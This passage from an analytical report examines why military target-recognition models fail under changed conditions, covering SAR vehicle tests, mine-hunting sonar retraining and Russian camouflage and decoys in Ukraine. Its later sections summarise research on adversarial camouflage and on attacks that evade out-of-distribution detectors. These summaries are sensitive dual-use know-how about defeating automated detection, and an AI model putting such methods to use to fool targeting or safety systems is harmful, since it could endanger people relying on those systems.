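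### Why new scenes are so hard

The scene test had 19,584 training images and the matched test had 68,091, so a shortage of data might partly explain the fall from 96.4% to 19.5%. Data volume alone does not explain it, though, because SARATR-X scores 85.2% on another test in the benchmark that has even fewer training images (18,071) but matching training and test conditions. That test covers 50 types, the 40 civilian ones plus MSTAR's ten.

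The variety of scenes might explain the difference, because those 18,071 images came from all the scenes and the 19,584 came from only two. Shaya's experiment makes a tighter comparison because it uses a single training set. Shaya trained ConvNeXt on the sandstone and bare-soil images, and it scored 96.8% on held-out images from those two scenes and 22.8% on images from the other three.

The 96.8% is too high, as are both matched scores, because random splitting puts near copies of the same view in the training and test sets. The real drop is therefore smaller than these figures suggest, but duplication would have to account for most of the matched score to explain the whole 74-point gap.

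The clutter problem persists in ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle blacked out, ConvNeXt still correctly identified 63.3% of vehicles in the matched 40-type test. Using the background alone, it scored 75.6% on the two open-ground scenes but only 6.9% on the new scenes. The background also reduced accuracy on the new scenes, where hiding it raised the score from 22.8% to 30.8%.

That recovers only 8 of the 74 points lost. Background may explain more of the loss than this suggests, because the square that Shaya kept around each vehicle was 80 pixels wide, while the median vehicle's bounding box was only 45. About two-thirds of the square was therefore still not vehicle, and a smaller one might recover more. It could not recover everything, because the vehicle's own signature changes when a building puts half of it in shadow or a tree's echoes overlap it.

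Viewing direction might also have contributed. The drone circled the city vehicles in steps of 5° and the open-ground ones in steps of 30°, so many city views fall between the angles the network had trained on. But the steps at the factory were also 30°, and ConvNeXt did only slightly better there (23.9%) than in the city (22.2%).

### Vehicles missing from the library

Shaya also measured how accuracy falls as the difference in depression angle grows, using 230 images per vehicle type in every run. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the 230 images over more angles did not help. With a 15° gap, networks trained at one angle averaged 57.9% and those trained at three averaged 56.3%. More images at every angle might have helped, but Shaya did not test that.

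A real reference library is likely to have images of some vehicles at a given angle but not others. Shaya simulated this by training a network on images of 30 types at both 15° and 60°, and of ten other types only at 15°. At 60°, the network scored 68.6% on the 30 types but only 9.0% on the other ten, well below the 22.4% achieved by a network trained without any 60° images. It assigned 89.5% of the images of those ten types to one of the 30, apparently because it had learned to associate the steeper angle with the types it had seen at that angle.

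Rushed retraining like Maven's in 2022 could have the same side effect. If the new images show only some of the enemy's vehicles in snow, the model may get better at recognizing those vehicles and worse at recognizing the rest, and its overall accuracy could still rise.

Shaya describes the result as a "confident identification" of the wrong vehicle, but the published results give only accuracy and the labels chosen, so they do not show how confident the network was. The network also had no way to decline to identify a vehicle. Shaya's proposed remedy does not depend on the network's confidence. The radar's angle is recorded for every image, so software can compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This check takes little computation and does not require a better network. However, it covers only conditions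 that the sensor records about itself, which do not include scene, the most damaging change in ATRNet-STAR.

### Simulated images and pretraining

Engineers can't capture radar images of every vehicle at every angle, so they also compute images from 3D models. The standard test of this approach is SAMPLE, the Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment, which pairs real images of ten vehicle types with simulated ones. It has 806 pairs for training, at depression angles of 14° to 16°, and 539 for testing, at 17°. Researchers can train a network on the simulated images and test it on the real ones to see what the simulation failed to capture.

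Success on SAMPLE is weak evidence that a model will work in a new theater. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that SAMPLE's creators used detailed records of the real vehicles to make the simulated images match. An opponent does not supply such records, and a tank with added armor or stowed equipment may differ a good deal from the model on file. SAMPLE also includes no variants of any vehicle, and its test angle is within 3° of every training angle. Liu and colleagues add that simulated images still differ from real ones in their clutter, their speckle and the way the target scatters the pulse.

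Pretraining gives clearer gains. Li and colleagues raised a small ConvNeXt's MSTAR test accuracy from 55% to 98% by starting from weights learned on ordinary photographs, which also made the model rely less on clutter. In *Unlocking Optical Prior*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that DINOv2, a strong model trained on photographs, substantially raised the baseline for sorting radar images into known and new categories, but differences between optical and radar imaging still limited it. They improved the results by training it further on matched pairs of optical and radar images.

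SARATR-X shows what pretraining on radar images can add. It shares its design with HiViT, a network that Liu and colleagues also tested with standard pretrained weights:

| Test | HiViT | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, 40 types | 86.8% | 96.4% |
| X band to Ku band | 70.7% | 89.2% |
| Depression, 15° to steeper | 31.4% | 39.9% |
| Open ground to new scenes | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| New scenes, woodland only | 3.8% | 2.7% |

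The gain was largest for the change of band, which was already mild, and disappeared in woodland. Shaya found a possible reason in tests with the vehicle hidden, where SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points above ConvNeXt, although the two did about equally well on whole images. A network may learn a lot about terrain texture by filling in hidden patches of radar images. Shaya has not tested that explanation, and the comparison covers only one radar foundation model.

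Domain adaptation instead adjusts a trained network with images from the new setting. Many methods train the network to represent old and new images alike, ignoring the differences between them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SED-FOD*, argue that this can be counterproductive with radar, because the bright points and shadows that change from one sensor to another also help to identify a vehicle. With only a few examples to learn from, the network may also mistake building edges and parking lots for vehicles. Their method keeps one set of features that all sensors share and several others that can vary with the sensor. It outperformed earlier methods in transfers between two collections of American radar images. It still needs a few fully labeled images from the new sensor, and it learns only to find vehicles, not to tell one type from another.

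## Mine-hunting sonar on unfamiliar seabeds

In the ATRNet-STAR tests, changing the scene hurt recognition most, and a radar records its own viewing angle but not the type of scene. Mine-hunting sonar has the same problem when the seabed changes. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the floor of the Red Sea looks different from the floor off Hawaii. "Your AI has to adapt to a different ocean," he said.

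The US Navy has mainly responded by retraining its recognition models faster. Engineers at SeeByte, an Edinburgh company that develops some of those models, have also written software that lets an underwater drone estimate during a mission how hard it is to recognize targets in its surroundings.

### How a mine looks to side-scan sonar

Side-scan sonar builds an image from echoes much as SAR does, but with sound. As it moves forward, a drone sends a pulse, or ping, to each side, and the echoes of each ping add one line to the image.

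A mine on flat sand appears as a bright highlight, where its near side reflects the sound, followed by a dark shadow. Recognition software uses both. On a flat seabed, the geometry is the same as for a radar shadow, written here with distances in place of the angle:

shadow length = r · h / (H − h)

where r is the horizontal distance from the sonar to the object, h is the object's height and H is the sonar's height above the seabed. With the sonar 5 meters up, an object half a meter tall casts a shadow of 1.1 meters at a distance of 10 meters and 3.3 meters at 30. But a sand ripple only 10 centimeters high also casts a shadow of 0.6 meters at 30 meters, so a rippled seabed fills the image with bright and dark stripes.

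Sand ripples appear as stripes in sonar images and cause both missed mines and false alarms. The software can miss a mine whose shadow merges with a ripple's shadow. Rocks and fish traps can also raise false alarms because they have their own highlights and shadows. Raising the alarm threshold removes some of these false detections, but also some detections of real mines. Marine growth and currents change how the mine itself looks, and on any seabed the sonar shows little detail in the nadir, the strip directly under the drone.

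A 2023 Navy SBIR request for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, says that developers built the existing software for uniform seabeds with little marine life. It asks for software that learns from operators' decisions in new places without getting worse in old ones. When a bidder asked about future sensors, the Navy replied that it did not expect algorithms to work on datasets they had not been trained on.

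Terrain explains only some of the Navy's difficulties. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a dissertation by a former Finnish naval officer, reports a sonar study in which poor sensor data caused the models to fail. Expectations can also be modest. In one request for systems to find mines on a cluttered seabed, DIU preferred at least a 60% probability of correct classification and at most a 40% probability of false alarm.

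### Project AMMO

Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) aims to turn the kind of retraining that Maven's team improvised for Ukraine into a routine process. DIU signed up five software companies in 2022 to build tools to support the Navy's recognition models. Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory develop the models themselves, according to Edwards's *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*.

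DIU's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* says the pipeline must monitor models after deployment, get data back from the field, retrain quickly, and compile each new model for the hardware it will run on. The monitoring looks for data drift, the industry's term for distribution shift that appears during use. A network turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar vectors. Software then compares recent vectors with those from training, which requires no labels. The vendor's account, Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, adds that the system sends alerts and plots the vectors on a map, where images of an unfamiliar seabed might form a separate cluster. DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO* describes a similar use of clusters to find new targets.

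In these descriptions, drift prompts people to act rather than starting retraining automatically. Developers look at the unusual images to work out what has changed. They then need labeled examples to train a new model, which they send to the drone the next time it surfaces. DIU has not said how much drift justifies a new model. The decision takes judgment because drift shows only that the images have changed, and a detector may still work well on sand of an unfamiliar texture.

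Labels remain a bottleneck. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, Haase, who leads a Navy team working on these models, says he wishes they could learn from one example or none, but that this is not yet possible.

AMMO's best-documented result is its speed. DIU said the tools cut the time to update a model by 97% at a naval exercise in fall 2023. Verdict (2024), citing a DIU post, reports a drop from six months to a few days, which fits, since 3% of six months is about five and a half days. *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs*, from Domino Data Lab, another of the vendors, claims a larger gain, with retraining cut from 12 months to six days and deployment from six months to six days. None of these accounts makes clear whether these times include collecting and labeling the images.

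Neither DIU nor the vendors appear to have published any gain in accuracy. A Navy commander said AMMO had improved target detection but gave no figure. Campbell told Bloomberg that AI had halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions were two days shorter and used 10 fewer sailors. Those savings don't show that the models are more accurate, because a model that missed more mines would also leave sailors with less to review.

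Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that AMMO was expanding beyond mines. In April 2026, Domino won a Navy contract worth up to $99.7 million to extend its role, as Stone (2026) reported in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*. Domino's chief operating officer gave Stone a hypothetical example: if drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic had to find Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy could be ready in a week instead of a year. The drones would still need some way to cope with the new seabed until the update arrived.

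### Retraining during the mission

SeeByte's engineers had earlier tried to shorten the wait to a few minutes. In *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system*, de Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues (2020) retrained a recognizer every 10 images during a mission. An operator labeled each new image, which takes an experienced person about 10 seconds. Each retraining mixed images from the mission with images from the original training set, and the researchers tested whether choosing original images that resembled the current seabed helped.

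They measured resemblance by texture. The software cuts small squares from a sonar image and runs them through a network that reduces each to a short list of features. It then builds a histogram for each of 64 features, showing how its values are spread across the image. To compare images A and B, it adds up the differences between their histograms:

D(A, B) = Σ_k EMD(A_k, B_k)

EMD is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one histogram into the other, as if the bars were piles of earth. Moving 30% of the squares by one bin gives a distance of 0.3, and moving them by two bins gives 0.6. The older images with the smallest D go into the next round of training.

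The researchers simulated 160 seabed domains, which combined various seafloors with eight levels of sensor noise, and placed cones, wedges and cylinders in a fifth of the images. They first trained the recognizer on 49 simple domains, mostly flat or gently rippled, because the real data they had was like that. It then scored 81.3 out of 100 mAP on missions over one type of seabed and 80.5 on missions that crossed several. Retraining changed those scores by the following number of points:

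| Seabed | Mission images used | No older images | Random older images | Similar older images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | latest | +2.2 | +5.3 | +6.9 |
| One type | hardest | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.1 |
| One type | most similar | +3.6 | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| Several types | latest | −4.0 | +3.6 | +3.8 |
| Several types | hardest | +0.4 | +4.3 | +4.9 |
| Several types | most similar | +1.1 | +4.8 | +5.3 |

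Choosing similar older images beat choosing random ones in every row, but only by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Including any older images usually mattered more than how they were chosen. A recognizer retrained on only the latest 10 images lost 4 points on mixed seabeds, probably because it had adapted to ground the drone was about to leave.

The gains may not carry over to real seabeds, since both the terrain and the objects were simulated. The test missions also seem to have drawn on all 160 domains, including the 49 already familiar to the recognizer, so the starting scores don't measure its performance on unfamiliar domains alone. The method needs an operator who can see the images and send back labels throughout the mission, which is often impossible with a submerged drone.

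### Mapping hard terrain without labels

In *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (2024), Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues removed the need for an operator during the mission. Three of the four authors work for SeeByte, which sells this kind of software, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated their tests.

Their first method measures difficulty by planting imaginary mines in the drone's own sonar images:

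1. The software estimates the height of the seabed at each point from the sonar image.
2. It places a 3D model of a target at a random spot and computes the echoes and shadow that the target would produce there.
3. A generative adversarial network, trained to produce realistic images, adjusts the result to look like the output of the particular sonar.
4. The recognizer runs on the altered image. The software knows where it put the targets, so it can mark each as found or missed.
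5. The software repeats this with new random positions and averages the results into a map of detection rates.

The drone's detection rate can be measured without knowing where the real mines are, because the locations of the planted ones are known. False alarms are a little harder to count, because a detection far from any planted target is presumably an error but could be a real mine.

The map becomes more precise with more repetitions. If the true detection rate at some spot is 70%, ten planted targets give an estimate with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. A hundred targets reduce the error to about 5 points. Guerneve and colleagues report that the process takes from half a second to a minute for an image of 1,000 pings, depending on the accuracy required, which is fast enough to run on board.

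In their example, the recognizer found fewer of the planted targets among marine growth than on flat seabed, and fewer at long range, where shadows cover more of the image. Experienced operators would expect both results. The researchers did not compare the predicted detection rates with the rates for real mines on the same ground, which is the comparison a navy would most want to see.

The second method sorts terrain by appearance. Before the mission, a network describes thousands of seabed patches, each 3 meters square, and an algorithm called K-means groups them. It assigns each patch to the nearest group center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. An operator then looks at typical patches from each group and names the group, for example flat, rippled or overgrown. During the mission, the drone gives each new patch the name of the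 group it most resembles.

On six simulated missions over different seabeds, the grouping was 85% precise, meaning about that share of patches were grouped with others from the same mission. Most errors came from acoustic artifacts, such as open water appearing in a patch. Outside sonar experts confirmed that the names suited real images, but the paper gives no figure for their agreement.

This grouping cannot flag an unfamiliar type of seabed. K-means assigns every patch to the nearest group, so a type missing from the earlier data still gets an existing name, much as a softmax classifier must choose among the classes on its list. A limit on the distance to the nearest center could catch such patches, but Guerneve and colleagues do not describe one. The first method does not depend on a list of seabed types, because it tests the recognizer directly on the ground the drone has reached.

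### Going back for another look

Guerneve and colleagues connected the first method to Neptune, SeeByte's software for planning drone missions. An operator sets the lowest acceptable detection rate before launch. Neptune divides the search area into a grid, marks the cells where the detection rate falls below that limit, and sends the drone back over them at the end of the mission. Other systems hand the decision to a person when conditions are hard, but a drone with battery left can collect better data first.

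A second sonar pass helps most when it comes from a different direction. Sand ripples cast strong shadows when the beam crosses them and weak ones when it runs along them, so how hard it is to find mines in a patch can depend on the viewing direction. Tests over several passes confirmed this, and the researchers concluded that a full difficulty map needs two passes at right angles.

Suppose each pass finds 60% of the mines in a difficult area. If the misses were independent, two passes would find 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The real gain will usually be smaller, because marine growth that hides a mine from one side may hide it from the other too. SeeByte demonstrated returning for a second pass on a simulated mission but did not report how many more targets it found.

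### Hard conditions that do not show

SeeByte's work supports the idea that a system can estimate how hard its surroundings are without knowing the right answers, provided that the difficulty shows in the terrain. An operator's idea of difficult terrain may still be wrong for a particular model. *Why Domain Matters* (Wille, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector of sea urchins, starfish and other marine animals on underwater photographs. The detector scored 0.900 mAP on complex backgrounds and only 0.742 on simple ones. Photographs of animals differ greatly from sonar images of mines, and the photographs with simple backgrounds may have shown smaller or sparser animals. But a drone using this detector would have gone back to the wrong places if it had relied on a person's labels of "simple" and "complex" to decide where to look again. Planting targets avoids this mistake because it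 measures the model's performance directly.

Planted targets may also be easier to find than real ones. A computer model of a mine has no barnacles unless someone adds them, and its edges may be cleaner than those of a mine that has spent a month in a current. The map would then overstate detection performance everywhere, though it could still rank areas correctly by difficulty.

The ranking fails when the mine, rather than the seabed, makes detection difficult. If the drone plants models of Russian mines while searching for differently shaped Iranian ones, flat sand will get a high score that applies only to the Russian mines. Buried mines are a worse problem, because a mine under smooth sand may leave no highlight or shadow. The drone would mark that area as easy and not go back.

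## Camouflage and decoys in the war in Ukraine

Russian forces in Ukraine have painted stripes on trucks, laid tires on the wings of bombers and dressed mannequins as soldiers, apparently in part to make recognition models fail. Unlike a snowfield or a rippled seabed, which causes errors only by accident, an enemy can try another trick when one stops working. Photographs show that Russian forces use these tricks, but there is much less evidence of how much the tricks reduce the accuracy of Ukrainian software.

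### Why an average score misleads

Suppose a detector finds 95% of vehicles in the open, 80% of those among trees and 30% of those under netting. If 70% of vehicles are in the open, 20% are among trees and 10% are under netting, its average accuracy is:

0.70 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% + 0.10 × 30% = 85.5%

However, the opponent decides where the vehicles are. If the opponent puts all of them under netting, the detector's overall accuracy is only 30%, even though its accuracy in each condition has not changed. In general, a test estimates Σ pᵢaᵢ, where pᵢ is how often condition i occurs and aᵢ is the accuracy in that condition. An opponent who can freely choose the pᵢ can push this sum down to the smallest aᵢ.

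Few opponents can freely choose how to conceal their vehicles, because netting costs money and slows a unit down. If the opponent can move only half the vehicles under netting and the rest keep their original mix, the detector finds about 58%.

This also affects which model a military should buy. A second detector that finds 75% of vehicles in every condition would score 10.5 points below the first in an ordinary test. But it would do better than the first once the opponent moved about a fifth of the vehicles under netting, and the opponent could not push it below 75% by choosing among these three conditions.

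Weather can also keep a model performing at its worst, as snow did with Maven, but a snowfall ends regardless of the model's performance, while an opponent can keep using whatever camouflage or decoys work against the model.

Camouflage mostly causes covariate shift, since a striped truck is still a truck, while decoys cause concept shift.

### Striped trucks and hidden vehicles

Russian trucks with striped paint appeared on social media around the end of May 2026, while Ukrainian drones were attacking Russian supply routes. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes zebra stripes and leaflike swirls that cover most of each truck, including the wheels. The patterns resemble the "dazzle" paint that Britain's Royal Navy introduced in 1917 to make a ship's course and speed hard to judge through a periscope.

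Zebra stripes might confuse target-recognition software because models associate shapes, textures, markings and colors with each type of target, according to Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). Russian vehicles often share the same paint schemes, so a truck in an unfamiliar scheme lacks some of the features that the model learned to associate with trucks.

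It is unknown whether the paint works. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) said it depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on how a drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras. Newdick notes that the stripes may not interfere with infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths. The paint also makes a truck more conspicuous to people, so it helps only where no human is watching the video. Because nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, developers could train a drone to look for the stripes.

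The evidence is slightly better for the tires, which Russia began laying on parked aircraft in about August 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane from above with tires on its wings. She was in a position to know, but Newdick's account of her remarks includes no detection rates.

Ordinary concealment may matter more than any of this. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. "Automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets," he said in Air Force Times, because the targets are camouflaged. He added that it works well in massive offensives, where the targets are not camouflaged. This is a spoken estimate from one manufacturer, and he did not say how many of the same targets a human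 operator would have found.

Ukraine's Defense Ministry gives a higher figure, saying that systems trained on its data help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). This may not conflict with Matviyuk's figure. The ministry can only calculate a percentage of the targets it knows about, so a truck that nobody ever found is left out. Its figure may also include targets that software and people found together, while Matviyuk was speaking of automatic targeting alone.

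### Decoy drones, mannequins and dummy launchers

Decoys are much older than machine vision. Finabel (2025), an association of European armies, cites the wooden "Quaker guns" of the US Civil War. During NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, Yugoslav forces in Kosovo set out dummy tanks and guns, and NATO aircraft bombed some of them. Estimates of how many real tanks the bombing destroyed still differed widely after the war. Human crews and analysts chose those targets, so a decoy that fools a neural network might well have fooled a person too.

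Russia's decoy drones are the best-documented example in Ukraine. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes foam and wooden drones whose radar echo is so similar to an armed Shahed attack drone's that defenders treat them as a threat. It cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones launched at Ukraine, though a Ukrinform story it links to puts the share at about 40%. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. According to ABC News' *Operation False Target*, one type of decoy also carries a camera that reveals the positions of Ukraine's air defenses.

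Even software that spots these decoys well would leave defenders with a hard choice. Suppose 50 of 100 incoming drones are armed, and the software dismisses 80% of the decoys but also 4% of the armed drones. Relying on it would save 40 interceptors but let two armed drones through. That might be worthwhile when interceptors are expensive and scarce, but shooting at everything makes more sense with the $2,500 interceptor drones that Ukraine now builds.

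The decoy drones have made defenders use up interceptors. This does not show that the drones have fooled a trained classifier. Maurin saw Russian soldiers respond to a fake radio call, but he calls the effect of deception on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal. He expects a new false signature to work mainly when the enemy first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake.

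The evidence from mannequins is weaker. In November 2026 the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ published images of uniformed mannequins at fake roadside positions, which imitate the mobile teams that shoot down Ukrainian drones. Geekweek Interia's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* reports that the channel's analysts think the mannequins are "probably" a response to drones that find targets with AI. The images do not show that any drone mistook a mannequin for a soldier. Russia also has other reasons to use mannequins, which can make a position look better defended than it is and draw attacks that reveal where the attackers are. Similar reports go back to 2024.

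Some decoys are clearly meant to fool people. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described a dummy launcher that Russian troops had left easy to see, near better-hidden equipment. After Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the weapon that fired, and they may stop once they find the dummy. In a second case, troops disguised a damaged tank as the one that had been firing and hid the working tank nearby. Ukraine's 42nd Brigade noticed both tricks, but successful ones would not appear in such reports. Software might not help, because it could correctly mark the dummy as something that looks like a launcher and the operator might still stop searching.

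### Tests of camouflage on scale models

Researchers have tested computed camouflage patterns against detectors, mostly in simulators and on model cars. They usually adjust a pattern until a detector whose inner workings they can see stops recognizing a simulated vehicle, then try the pattern on other detectors. The tests on other detectors are more relevant to war, because an army rarely has a copy of its opponent's software.

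Simulated tests of adversarial camouflage can be thorough. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tests a vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA from 1,440 viewing angles, at eight elevations between 0° and 60° and every 2° around the vehicle. Its physical tests use 1:24 scale cars, photographed from various angles and distances.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports tests of adversarial camouflage on a 1:18 scale car. The camouflage succeeded 66% to 73% of the time against three groups of detectors, including convolutional networks and newer vision transformers. The success rate was lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. In simulation, a pattern designed for an SUV also worked on a sports car and a minibus.

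*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that used a projector and 3D-printed models 18 centimeters long. For one set of scenes, the detector's confidence in the camouflaged vehicles stayed below 0.55 with one method of generating patterns and below 0.22 with another. At an alarm threshold of 0.5, a vehicle scored at 0.52 would still raise an alarm, but one scored at 0.2 would not, and a threshold low enough to catch it would probably cause many false alarms. The experiment had too few images for a reliable accuracy score, and the paper also shows cases in which the method failed.

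These tests make it plausible that paint alone can hide a vehicle from a detector, but they do not measure how often the Russian stripes succeed. The researchers designed their patterns to fool particular detectors, and the photographs give no evidence that Russian crews did the same. Mud on a real truck, or haze between it and a drone a kilometer away, could blur such a pattern, but could also make the truck harder to detect.

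### How long a new pattern works

Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life". In the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he says developers would need to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defense technology program, said that Russian forces continuously test new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers adapt.

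The outcome depends on how quickly one side changes its camouflage and the other retrains its detectors. Suppose a new pattern appears every 60 days and cuts a detector's accuracy from 85.5% to 30% until developers have retrained it. If retraining takes 20 days, accuracy averages 67% over the cycle. If it takes 10 days, the average is 76%. If the pattern changes every 20 days and retraining still takes 20, accuracy stays at 30% because each retrained detector is ready only when the next pattern appears. These numbers assume that every vehicle is repainted at once, which would be difficult for a large army.

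Ukraine has some advantages in this race. People easily recognize striped trucks, so labeling images of them is simple once drones have filmed enough. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that the small models on Ukrainian drones run on cheap chips and that developers can retrain them quickly. But paint is also cheap, and Moore warned that programmers could put enormous effort into computer vision and gain little once a new pattern appeared.

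### Combat footage as training data

Both countries now collect combat video centrally to train models. In January 2026, Ukraine launched the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies can train and test their algorithms (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June, more than 100 companies were using it, according to UNN's *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ*.

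In March, Ukraine's Defense Ministry announced that it would open battlefield data to allies. An August agreement made Britain the first foreign partner with access to the ministry's Avengers AI Labs platform. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that up to 12 British companies will be able to train models there. They will not receive the images; developers submit their code to the platform, which trains the model without letting them copy the data, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*.

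Five million frames would make about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. The ministry has said that its annotated frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights. If both figures describe the same collection, it averages no more than about 500 frames per flight. It would then be far more varied than 46 hours of one scene, and would probably contain fewer of the near copies that inflated scores in the desert vehicle tests.

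Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, reports that a separate, much larger dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users contains more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. Hours of footage are not comparable to labeled frames, since people have to label footage before most detectors can learn from it.

Russia has a similar program. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reported in October 2026 that more than 40 organizations were connected to a Russian Defense Ministry service with video from several types of drone. The ministry has set a common standard for labels, and the service checks that developers' uploads are complete and in the right format. These checks would not catch a wrong label, so if a crew hits a dummy tank and records it as a real one, the footage will train the next model to make the same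 mistake.

This data also ages quickly. Elena Davlikanova of CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that Russian troops often add cages, improvised armor or camouflage structures to their vehicles. A model trained on older images may not recognize a modified tank. She says the innovation cycle at the front lasts months, or sometimes weeks. Old footage remains useful for vehicles that have not changed, but a large archive can contain very little footage of what the enemy is using now.

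### Is it a universal dataset?

Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian volunteer group that develops drone technology, told CEPA that Ukraine has accumulated "essentially a universal military dataset", meaning that it covers a wide range of targets, including vehicles, drones and infantry, with detailed labels. He also said that a company that wants to intercept Shahed drones needs thousands of images of them from different angles, which suggests a limit to the dataset's use elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a company that wants to find Chinese amphibious vehicles needs images of those vehicles.

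The earlier cases give more reasons for doubt. The reported success rate of Maven's models fell by more than half between Afghanistan and the jungle of the Philippines. Radar classifiers trained on open ground did badly in woodland even when the vehicles were the same. The Ukrainian collection must contain a lot of Russian equipment in fields, tree lines and ruined towns, and presumably very little jungle or open ocean. Other armies will also hide their equipment differently. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the Chinese military is teaching troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them.

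The data should transfer better to other theaters for some targets than for others. Shaheds are an Iranian design, and Ukraine has sent more than 200 personnel to the Middle East to help defend its partners against Iranian air attacks. A Shahed looks much the same there, and the sky behind it varies less than the ground does. Armies outside Russia also use Russian and Soviet-designed tanks. Even where the targets are new, a model trained on millions of combat images may need fewer local ones. That would make the collection a good starting point for retraining, but it would not make it universal. Testing a model trained on the collection against labeled images from another theater would show how well it works there, but no such result appears to be public.

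### Why detectors of unfamiliar inputs are weaker here

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the search for unfamiliar inputs, helps against some kinds of deception and is nearly useless against others:

| Deception | What the image resembles | Likely value of an OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid paint | Little in the training data | Useful, if the software examines that part of the image |
| Good concealment | Empty ground | Low |
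| Convincing decoy | A real target | Very low |

If dummy launchers and real ones produce the same distribution of images, so that p(x | dummy) = p(x | real), then any score computed from the image alone also has the same distribution for both, and no threshold can separate them better than chance. In practice dummies are never perfect, but the difference may be visible only at close range or to another kind of sensor. A plywood launcher may lack the heat of a running engine, and an opponent who wants to fool a thermal sensor has to imitate that heat too, which makes the decoy more expensive.

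An essay in War on the Rocks argues that spotting fake signals requires examples of real ones, and that an adversary can limit these examples or add signs of fakery to its real signals. Troops could similarly make a working launcher look like a dummy.

An opponent can also adapt to a known detector. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) describes an attack by Kaya and colleagues that alters images until a network's internal responses to them statistically resemble its responses to normal images. The attack evaded four detectors of manipulated images, two detectors of dataset shift and one OOD detector.

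*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searched for versions of unfamiliar images that OOD detectors would score as familiar, and found that simpler changes, such as rotating, stretching or recoloring an image, easily fooled them. Some of these detectors had an AUROC above 0.9 in ordinary tests. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The survey also reports that OOD detectors did much worse at noticing kinds of physical patches that were absent from their training.

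An attacker can even start from an irrelevant image. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) describes altering unfamiliar images so that a classifier would assign them a chosen label. Up to 97.3% of the altered images got past MagNet, a defense against manipulated images, and received that label.

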